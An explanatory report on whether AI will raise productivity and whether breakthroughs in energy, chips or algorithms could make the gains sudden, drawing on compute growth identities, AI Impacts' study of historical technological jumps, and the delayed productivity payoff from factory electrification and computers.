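# When AI will raise productivity, and whether breakthroughs in energy or computing could make the gains sudden

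## From electricity and chips to economic growth: the links in a forecast

Productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given amount of work. Productivity growth accounts for most of the long-run rise in living standards, and economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to it. Some expect a few tenths of a percentage point of extra growth a year, while others expect an unprecedented acceleration. Most forecasts on both sides extrapolate past trends, such as growth in computing power, AI test scores or output per worker. A breakthrough that made energy abundant or computation far cheaper would break some of those trends. Whether it would also raise productivity suddenly depends on how much of the gain carries through each link between electricity supply and measured economic output.

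### What productivity measures

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that in the third quarter of 2025, output of US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 5.4% and hours worked grew at 0.5%, so labor productivity grew at 4.9%. Over the full year, it grew only 1.9%. Quarterly figures vary a lot and are often revised (the Bureau later changed the 4.9% to 5.2%), so forecasters prefer averages over several years. The average for the current US business cycle is 2.2% a year.

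Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the measured quantities of labor and capital do not explain. Suppose output grows 3% a year, hours worked grow 1%, the stock of machines and buildings grows 3%, and a third of income goes to the owners of capital. Labor productivity then grows 2%. Weighted by their shares of income, labor and capital account for about 1.7 points of output growth, and the remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. The difference between labor productivity and TFP matters for AI because data centers count as capital, so a country that builds many of them can raise output per hour without much change in TFP.

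A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and much of the optimism about AI rests on the assumption that AI is one too.

### The chain and its two identities

Chips use electricity to do arithmetic. How much they do with a given amount of electricity depends on their efficiency, the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. The computing work available to train or run AI systems is called compute, and researchers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. More compute makes AI systems more capable, and so do better algorithms, which get more out of each FLOP. Productivity rises if firms adopt these systems and the systems save labor or improve what the firms sell.

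Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI, built *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy that follows much the same sequence. Its first module converts investment into compute and better algorithms. The second uses those to estimate the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them, and the third puts these estimates into a standard growth model. Some of the extra output is then reinvested in chips and research, which feeds back into the first module. *GATE* leaves out the supply of training data, productivity growth from anything other than AI, and the new tasks that may appear as old ones disappear.

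The first links obey an accounting identity:

**compute = power × operations per joule × time**, or C = P × E × T

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the US electric-power research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, gives figures for the Memphis site where Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 3 model. The site had at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts, or about 1,500 watts per chip. Each chip draws 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment use the rest. This fits the rule in Ostrovsky (2026), *What you need to know about AI energy use*, that less than half of an AI data center's power reaches the chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the site gets at most about 7 × 10¹¹ operations from each joule (one watt for one second). In 100 days at full speed, it could do about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. EPRI estimates that training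 Grok 3 took 4 × 10²⁶. A lower figure is expected because chips in a large cluster run well below their rated speed, and the training run may also have been shorter than 100 days.

Training compute is the product of power, chip efficiency and the length of training runs, so its annual growth factor is the product of theirs. EPRI estimates that training compute grows 4x a year, the length of training runs 1.26x, and chip efficiency 1.4x. These figures imply that power grew by 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.27x a year, close to the 2.2x that Epoch AI found by examining training clusters' power use directly.

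An identity does not show how a change in one term will affect the others. If chips became ten times as efficient, data centers could run the same compute on a tenth of the power, ten times the compute on the same power, or anything in between. EPRI warns that an efficiency breakthrough could speed up the growth of compute instead of saving electricity, especially if power limits training. Extra power would not necessarily increase compute either, because someone still has to buy the chips. Energy costs are small relative to hardware costs, as Ostrovsky notes, so even free electricity would only modestly reduce the cost of an AI data center.

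The second identity brings in algorithms:

**effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency**, or C* = C × A

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method gets the same test score with half the FLOP, A doubles and each chip can do the work of two. The studies behind *GATE* found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved roughly every 9 to 16 months. An algorithmic breakthrough can take effect much faster than a hardware breakthrough of the same size because it improves every chip already in service. Better chips help only as firms buy them, and in *GATE* the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete at about 30% a year.

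Forecasters often multiply the growth rates together. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), starts from dollars instead of watts. It multiplies annual growth of 1.5x in compute per dollar, 2.5x in spending and 3x in algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25x, then rounds down to 10x a year for effective compute.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust that product. They usually estimate A as a leftover, the improvement in capability that extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to TFP, which economists estimate the same way. But the leftover depends on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers at the largest scales have gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers have seen gains much closer to the pace of hardware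 improvement. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), capability plotted against the logarithm of training compute forms roughly a straight line. The second identity holds if better algorithms lift the whole line. If they make the line steeper, developers with more compute benefit more, and A is no longer a single number.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that a shortage of energy or chips would also slow algorithmic progress, so relieving the shortage would both add compute and speed up that progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a different explanation for the same data, which is that researchers developed algorithms suited to large training runs because compute kept growing. If so, they might find algorithms suited to small runs under a long-term limit on compute. Nobody has yet trained the most advanced models under such a limit for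 long enough to find out.

The links after effective compute do not hold by definition. Genewein and colleagues consider growth in compute fairly tractable to forecast, but its translation into capability hard. They think steady exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between. Adoption is even less predictable because it depends on what managers, customers and regulators decide.

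### Jumps, slopes and delays

A discontinuity is a single jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the growth rate, with no such jump. Both can eventually reach the same level, and people often confuse them.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score, has risen faster since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports a rise of 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At these rates, the gap after one year is 8 points, a little over a year's progress at the slower pace. After five years it is 40 points, or nearly seven years' progress at the slower pace, even if no single release looks dramatic.

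Forecasters often cannot tell at the time whether a jump is a one-off or the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts, a research group, set out a rule for this in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, for its survey of historical jumps. Its researchers kept the old trend as their best guess after one surprising data point, and started a new, faster trend after two in a row.

A third case is a jump in capability that reaches the economy slowly, so a forecast that correctly predicts the breakthrough can still be badly wrong about productivity. Suppose a laboratory releases a system that can do most of an accountant's work. AI capability jumps that day, but output per hour in accounting doesn't change at first. It might then rise gradually over ten years as firms change their software, contracts and staff. Genewein and colleagues mention the view that AI may prove a "normal technology"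 in roughly this sense, with profound effects that arrive at a pace societies can adapt to.

### How many years a breakthrough is worth

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of more than ten years substantial and those of more than a hundred large.

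Most trends in AI are exponential, and the calculation changes slightly. A quantity that multiplies by g each year has multiplied by gⁿ after n years. To find how long it takes to match a one-off gain of factor k, set gⁿ = k and solve:

**years of progress = ln k / ln g**

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the gain itself takes time to arrive, subtract that time.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, a tenfold gain in training compute equals about 1.4 years of growth (ln 10 / ln 5). Across the interval, it equals between 1.3 and 1.7 years.

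Doubling the world's electricity supply would equal about 20 years of growth at 3.6% a year (ln 2 / ln 1.036), the rate the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts for demand from 2026 to 2030 in *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. At 2025's rate of 3%, it would equal about 23 years. The IEA's mid-2026 update, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, forecasts growth of 3.6% for 2026 and 3.8% for 2027.

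The same sum for several links of the chain:

| Trend | Growth a year | A doubling is worth | A tenfold gain is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute (Epoch AI) | 5x | 5 months | 1.4 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Genewein and colleagues) | 3x | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips (EPRI) | 1.4x | 2.1 years | 6.8 years |
| World electricity demand (IEA) | 1.036x | 20 years | 65 years |
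| US labor productivity (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 1.022x | 32 years | 106 years |

So a historic breakthrough in energy can have only a minor effect on AI. If a new power source doubled the world's electricity overnight, and AI's share doubled with the rest, AI compute would at best double under the first identity, an increase that the current trend produces in five months. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 3,300 gigawatts, and AI uses tens of gigawatts. If AI received all of the new supply, along with the chips to use it, its compute might rise a hundredfold, which is just under three years of growth at the current trend. To count as even a ten-year jump by AI Impacts' standard, a single step would have to multiply training compute by nearly ten million.

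A breakthrough equals more years of growth when the trend it is compared with is slower. AI-focused data centers increased their electricity use by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. At that rate, a doubling equals 1.7 years of growth instead of 20. EPRI thinks growth of 4x a year in training compute must slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s. Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories to take up a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on total chip production. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has lately grown about 2.5x a year. If training compute slowed to that pace, a tenfold gain would equal 2.5 years of growth. At 1.5x a year, it would equal 5.7 years. A breakthrough in 2040 could well matter more than the same breakthrough today, because growth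 without it would be slower.

### Levels and growth rates

Some forecasts of AI's economic effect are about the level of output ("AI will make the economy 10% larger"), and others are about its growth rate ("AI will add one percentage point to growth"). The two are easy to confuse because a 10% gain spread over a decade also adds about one point a year, raising productivity growth from 2.2% to roughly 3.2%. In year eleven, though, growth falls back to 2.2%. If the entire 10% came in one year, growth that year would be above 12%, but by year ten the economy would be the same size as if the gain had been gradual, unless the gain also sped up later invention.

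Doubling income per person in 15 years takes growth of about 4.7% a year. If people work the same hours, labor productivity has to grow that fast too. At 2.2% a year, productivity would rise by 39% in 15 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported productivity growth at an annual rate of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025. That is fast enough to double income in just under 15 years, but growth would have to stay near that rate for almost 60 quarters.

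### Why 5 to 20 years is an awkward distance

For the next few years, forecasters can look at what companies are building, but hardly anyone has committed money to a particular data center for 2038. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to figures used in *GATE*. Epoch AI expects that in January 2028 Meta's Hyperion data center will have more than twice the computing capacity of the largest data center today. The IEA's electricity forecast runs to 2030.

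From there, forecasters have to extrapolate, and the results soon become absurd. If power for the largest training run kept growing 2.2x a year from the 150 megawatts of the Memphis site, one run would draw about 20,000 gigawatts after fifteen years, six times the world's average electricity use in 2025. Growth has to slow before then, and forecasters must guess when. Small errors in the assumed growth rate also compound. Training compute that grows 6x a year would be about 8 times as large after five years as compute that grows 4x a year, and more than 400 times as large after fifteen.

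A forecast covering 5 to 20 years has to account for how long a technology takes to build and adopt, because those delays can last as long as the forecast period. A forecast for the end of the century could assume that every firm able to use the technology already does. Suppose fusion power or a radically better chip arrives in year eight, takes two years to build at scale, and then takes ten years to spread through offices and factories. Productivity would not show the full effect until year twenty. A 15-year forecast that correctly predicted the date of the invention would still include only about half of the adoption.

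## Past technological jumps: how often trends broke, and why

That 15-year forecast took the date of the invention as given. Older technologies give some idea of how often such breaks happen and what causes them. AI Impacts collected past jumps to judge whether AI might advance in the same way, and published them in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept expanding until 2020. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarized the results for 37 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the power of explosives. (The group's summary tables count 38, and its percentages use that number.)

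### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Many came from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, and a bounty for good examples. Researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for measures of progress with usable historical data. For a cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, they could use the pounds of cotton one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injured workers. The choice matters because a machine can greatly improve one of these measures and barely change another. AI Impacts had not examined, or had not finished examining, about fifty of the suggestions.

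At each data point, the researchers estimated what someone who knew only the earlier data would have expected. They assumed either a linear or an exponential trend, favoring the exponential when in doubt, and used the average rate of progress between two earlier points. They subtracted the years that had actually passed from the years of progress made, so a technology that stalls for a century and then makes a century's progress at once doesn't count as a jump.

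In 1919, Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, averaging 106 knots. The speed of the fastest ocean liners had risen from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, a gain of 0.22 knots a year. At that pace, the extra 80 knots would have taken roughly 360 years. Ten years had passed since the last liner record, so the flight was about 350 years ahead of the trend.

A researcher then judged by eye whether the old trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it, and AI Impacts called the jumps that passed "robust". The judgment also depended on the curve assumed for the old trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* (1858) weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it compared the ship with the Royal Navy's largest warships and found it about 400 years ahead of the trend. But warship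 size had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Extrapolating the hyperbola in 1855 would have predicted the ship's size fairly well but been badly wrong about later ships, because on many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years.

AI Impacts found ten events that produced a robust jump of more than 100 years. Five more, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from their trends by at least 10 years, and often by more than 100, but the earlier data were too noisy, short or sparse for these jumps to be very surprising. Across all its trends, AI Impacts measured 39 jumps of more than 100 years (one event can cause several) and judged only 14 of them robust.

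| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Early use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Royal tomb |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Ran at a loss, later laid cables |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Failed after about a month |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Lasting service |
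| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Shelled Paris |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Won a newspaper's prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | About 130 | Road traffic into New York |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | War |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Weapons test |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | Laboratory research |

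### Nuclear explosives: a new source of energy

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the weight of TNT that does the same job as one unit of it. Over about a thousand years, inventors raised it from around 0.5 to 2. In 1945 it reached about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at roughly 7,000 years of progress, assuming exponential growth. Linear growth at the earlier rate would have taken about three million years. The bomb broke the trend on any reasonable curve, but the size of such a large jump in years means little because it depends so heavily on the curve chosen.

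Earlier explosives released chemical energy from the bonds between atoms. A fission bomb releases energy from the nucleus, which stores far more per kilogram. The bomb also needs a critical mass of material, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller lump to keep the chain reaction going. Engineers therefore couldn't start with a nuclear bomb slightly better than TNT and improve it year by year. Spending also jumped suddenly, as the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

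Spending on the atomic bomb was sudden because people realized late that it was possible. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists generally thought the bomb impossible a few years before it was built. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that by the time anyone understood it was feasible, it was already worth building at huge expense. In a field where people have long known what is possible, they would more likely have started earlier and spent gradually.

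Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram, but perhaps not per dollar. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they delivered explosive force more cheaply than conventional weapons, though it considers its evidence weak. It suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. If so, productivity forecasters should give more weight to the smooth cost trend than to the jump in power per kilogram, since productivity also compares output with input.

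### Flight and missiles: a faster trend crosses a threshold

The 1919 flight across the Atlantic needed no new physics. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too small a lead for AI Impacts to count as a break in the trend. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Planes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic speed record because they couldn't fly far enough. Once they could, the record reflected all those gains at once.

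A simple example shows how large such a jump can get. Suppose a new technology starts at half the old one's performance but improves 20% a year, while the old one improves 2%. With nothing in its way, it would overtake after a little over four years, and the record would bend upward without a jump. If some other shortcoming keeps it out of use for 15 years, the record jumps on the day it enters by a factor of

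**0.5 × (1.20 / 1.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.7**

The size of the jump depends on the difference in growth rates and the length of the delay. Neither technology has to improve suddenly.

Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern with a stricter threshold. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Grace roughly calculates that a missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest. The fastest plane in AI Impacts' series for military payloads flew at 288 knots, so the first ballistic missile able to cross had to be about 24 times as fast. The Soviet R-7, tested in 1957, flew at around 10,000 knots and could have cut the journey from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

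Grace thinks a careful observer could have predicted this. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, and the speed needed for an ocean crossing can be calculated from physics. The observer would have had to plot rockets separately, because a chart of the fastest crossings contained only ships and planes until the jump.

### Superconductors: a jump followed by a faster trend

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first superconductor, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which must be colder than 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The record high for this temperature then rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. A theory published in 1957 explained the effect, and physicists thought it ruled out superconductors much above 30 kelvin.

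In 1986 researchers found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that superconducted at about 35 kelvin. This was 26 years ahead of trend, but the trend was uneven enough that AI Impacts did not call it robust. The following year a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that 58-kelvin gain would have taken 141 years. By 1988 similar materials had reached about 125 kelvin. AI Impacts estimates the new rate at 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old one.

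A forecaster who treated the 1987 jump as a one-off and went back to predicting 0.41 kelvin a year would have been wrong immediately. Sharp changes in growth rate often seem to accompany jumps. Grace counted 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The faster rate does not always last. After Djoser's pyramid, Egyptian builders broke the height record four more times in about a century, reaching 146.5 meters, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

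### How often jumps happen

Twelve of AI Impacts' 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust jump of more than a century's progress. AI Impacts regards this share as a loose upper bound at best for technologies in general, because the researchers chose trends that someone thought looked discontinuous. The share also covers each trend's whole history, sometimes thousands of years. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump per year, or 1.5% over 15 years. Most of the jumps came after 1800, though better records may explain part of this concentration. Although rare, the large robust jumps made up about 14% of the average trend's total progress.

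Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading a little about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities (24% of the sample) as big. He then assumed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 of 50, or 8%, and rounded this to about 10%.

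The assumed third is the weakest step. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of Sempere's technologies and found jumps in three, all of them large and robust. Eight is a tiny sample, but the result does not contradict Sempere. The researcher also noted that some of Sempere's categories are very broad. "Robotics" contains hundreds of technologies, so a jump in one of them is weak evidence about the chance of a jump in any particular one. Sempere suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him too quick to see them, but he also thinks AI Impacts rejects real jumps, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press, for lack of good data.

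To estimate timing, Sempere left out printing and measured how long each technology took to have its first big discontinuity, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start if that was later. The average was 88 years, which he converted to a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that ever have one. Multiplying that by his 10% gives about 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random, the same as AI Impacts' average. The agreement is partly luck, because AI Impacts' sample favors technologies with jumps, which raises its average, but also includes long stretches of early history with hardly any data, which lowers it.

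### Jumps and economic output

Few of the ten large jumps can have raised output soon. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds, and its owners sold it after years of losses. The Paris Gun could throw a shell 25 miles into the air, but the shell was small, the barrel wore out quickly and the gun was too inaccurate to reliably hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had thought it worth building. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' series shows no faster crossing after the 1919 flight until 1937. The second telegraph cable and the George Washington Bridge probably had the most early economic value, because people could use both for ordinary business as soon as they opened.

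Some much more famous inventions left no clear jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 put cotton cleaned per worker perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend, though the data are poor, and US cotton production was already growing just as fast before it. Penicillin made syphilis treatment far less unpleasant, but US deaths from the disease fell most steeply slightly before doctors could have used it widely. After the printing press, European book production doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, and this faster growth mattered more over the next two centuries than any single jump in the data.

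Grace found the same tendency across the whole collection. Features of products, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, counting the less robust jumps, while all other measures averaged 0.7. Only three trends tracked something close to net value after costs, and none of them jumped. Three trends are too few to prove much, and these were also the hardest to measure. But labor productivity is much closer to a measure of net value than to a product feature such as a tower's height.

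*Added techprior database* (2020), which contains Sempere's notes on each technology, describes a real jump in productivity within one industry. A glass-bottle machine introduced in 1905 let two-man crews make 17,280 bottles in 24 hours, while a team of six men and boys working by hand made 2,880 a day. Making a gross (144 bottles) cost 10 to 12 cents by machine and $1.80 by hand, a saving of about 94%. But if bottle-making had been 0.1% of the economy, this would have saved less than 0.1% of total output. A jump has to reach a large part of the economy, or many industries at once, before it shows up in national statistics.

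### What carries over to AI

Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if it does have one, a 2% chance of the jump coming in any given year. Together these imply about an 8% chance over 15 years, against 1.4% for a random technology. He admits he had no principled method for the adjustment, and mentions that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, may have been a discontinuity. A reader of his post disagreed, because GPT-3 followed a known relationship between a model's size and its performance, so any jump would have been in spending. The same reader calculated that even a secret trillion-dollar project, costing 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of 2020, would have been slightly under four years ahead of trend.

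The two AI trends that AI Impacts studied were also fairly smooth. Chess programs were never more than about four years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend, though that trend went back just two years.

A jump somewhere in energy, chips or algorithms is more likely than a jump in any single trend. If ten independent technologies each had a 1.4% chance of a jump over 15 years, the chance of at least one would be about 13%. But the gain would still have to pass through the other links to reach productivity, and history suggests that most record-breaking jumps do not get through many of them.

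The threshold mechanism seems the most useful for understanding AI. Suppose AI systems can complete longer tasks each year, but a firm can hand over its bookkeeping only once a system can close a month's accounts without serious errors. Output per bookkeeper might hardly change for years and then rise steeply, with no break in any AI trend. A forecaster who tracked only bookkeepers' productivity would miss the coming rise, but might anticipate it by also tracking task length and error rates. A new type of chip could also arrive suddenly if it improves for years in laboratories before any factory can make it in volume.

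The comparison between AI and older technologies is weak in several places. AI trends are so fast that a jump worth ten years of progress would be enormous, so AI could transform an industry without a jump large enough for AI Impacts to call it a discontinuity. Software is also much easier to copy than a ship or a bridge. Heavy investment, by contrast, may make progress smoother, if AI Impacts is right that people find more of the small improvements in whatever they care about most. Grace lists this as an open question. Sempere notes that his probabilities might apply only while humans do the research.

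Nearly all of AI Impacts' jumps are in the best performance anyone had achieved, and one ship or missile was enough to set a record. The most important difference with productivity is that output per hour is an average over every firm in the country, including those that have not yet bought the new machine or worked out how to use it.

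## Factory electrification and the computer: why productivity gains came decades later

American factories took about forty years to learn how to use electricity well. Paul David, a Stanford economist, described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzling over why computers had done so little for productivity. David dated the light bulb to 1879 and the first central power stations, in New York and London, to 1881. In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the power capacity that drove factory machinery. David suggested that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos (electric generators) everywhere but found no sign of their effect in the productivity statistics.

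### Twenty years of motors and no surge

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) compared the spread of motors with the output of American factories. The last column shows growth rates calculated from his index of output per hour.

| Year | Motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour in manufacturing (1879 = 100) | Annual growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 1.4% |
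| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 5.6% |

Electric motors took over half the work of driving factory machinery between 1899 and 1919, while productivity growth slowed slightly. Output per hour then rose 72% between 1919 and 1929. At the earlier rate of about 1.3% a year, that increase would have taken 42 years, so by AI Impacts' method manufacturing was 32 years ahead of trend in 1929. But the gain was spread over the decade, so it was a change in the growth rate rather than a discontinuity.

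The surge was also unusually broad. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that TFP growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. The exception, transportation equipment, had already boomed in the previous decade. After growing less than 1% a year for about thirty years, manufacturing TFP grew more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Across the whole private economy, TFP rose only about 2% a year, or 22% over the decade, because farms and most other businesses improved much less than factories did.

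### Why a new engine saved so little

Before electricity, a typical factory had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that ran under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day no matter how many machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

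At first, factory owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The looms, the layout and the weavers' work stayed the same, so output per hour could hardly change. The owner could save on power, but Devine found that fuel or purchased electricity usually made up 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the possible savings were small.

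In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. A department with no work could stop its shaft, and factories that made this change typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. Where fuel made up 3% of total costs, this cut total costs by at most 0.75%.

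### Why a new layout gained so much

The last step, called unit drive, gave each machine its own motor. This eliminated the need for shafts, so machines no longer had to stand in rows beneath them. It didn't make power much cheaper, though, and it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the production steps, which cut the time workers spent carrying things. Cranes could travel through the space where the belts had been. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a broken motor stopped one machine instead of a whole room. A growing firm could add a department without rehanging the shafts, and because its buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, it could build lighter ones with a single floor.

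In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Suppose a factory employs 100 people and makes 100 units a day. Free power would only lower its costs slightly, while a 25% gain from unit drive would let the same people make 125 units a day. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

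Crocker's figures came from early adopters, and firms with disappointing results had less reason to report them. The figures also seem too small to explain the productivity growth of the 1920s. Growth at the old rate would have raised output per hour by about 14% between 1919 and 1929. If every factory had also gained 30% from unit drive in that decade, the total would have been 48%, well short of the actual 72%. Either factories gained more from unit drive in the 1920s than Crocker's manufacturers had reported, or other changes accounted for much of the increase.

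David and Wright favor a combination of causes. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's moving assembly line also spread in these years, partly because of electric power.

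### What held factories back until the 1920s

Unit drive existed before 1900, but to use it widely, firms needed cheap electricity from power companies, among other things. In 1909, factories still generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Power companies' prices fell substantially after 1914–17, and by 1919 factories bought the electricity for 57% of their motor capacity. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines built for belts. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors.

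David and Wright think the greatest obstacle was that old factories still worked. Suppose a shaft-driven factory costs $90 to run for each batch of goods. A new electric factory costs $75 a batch to run, plus $20 to pay for the building and machines, or $95 in all. A firm that already has a shaft-driven factory will keep it, because the building and machines are already paid for. A firm that needs a new factory will choose the electric one, because a new shaft-driven factory would cost $90 plus the same $20, or $110 a batch. The better technology therefore spreads only as fast as firms expand or old factories wear out. Business investment was strong in the 1920s, and many firms built new plants.

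### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere but in the productivity statistics, a puzzle that became known as the Solow paradox. US labor productivity grew only 1.4% a year from 1973 to 1995, according to *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011), a history of how the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee noticed that productivity growth had sped up.

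David answered that it was too early to be disappointed in 1990, because about twenty years had passed since the first memory chips and microprocessors, roughly as long as from the invention of the light bulb to 1900. Businesses also had fewer computers than Solow's remark suggests. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and other office machines supplied no more than 1.5% of the services US businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and nearly 14% by 1990.

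Productivity growth picked up around 1995 and averaged about 2.8% a year until 2004. Computer and chip makers had become much more productive, which lowered their prices, so other firms bought more of their equipment. Some firms also reorganized around it, as Walmart did with its system for tracking sales and distribution. Growth then fell to an average of about 1.3% a year over the following decade. Nine years at 2.8% instead of 1.4% left output per hour about 13% higher than it would otherwise have been.

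### How forecasters missed the acceleration

The president's Council of Economic Advisers prepared its 1996 report just as productivity growth began to accelerate. Based on recent experience, it projected growth of 1.2% a year from late 1995 to the end of 2002. By 2001 it had raised its estimate of the underlying rate to 2.3%. Over the seven and a quarter years of the original forecast, productivity would grow by about 9% in total at the first rate and about 18% at the second.

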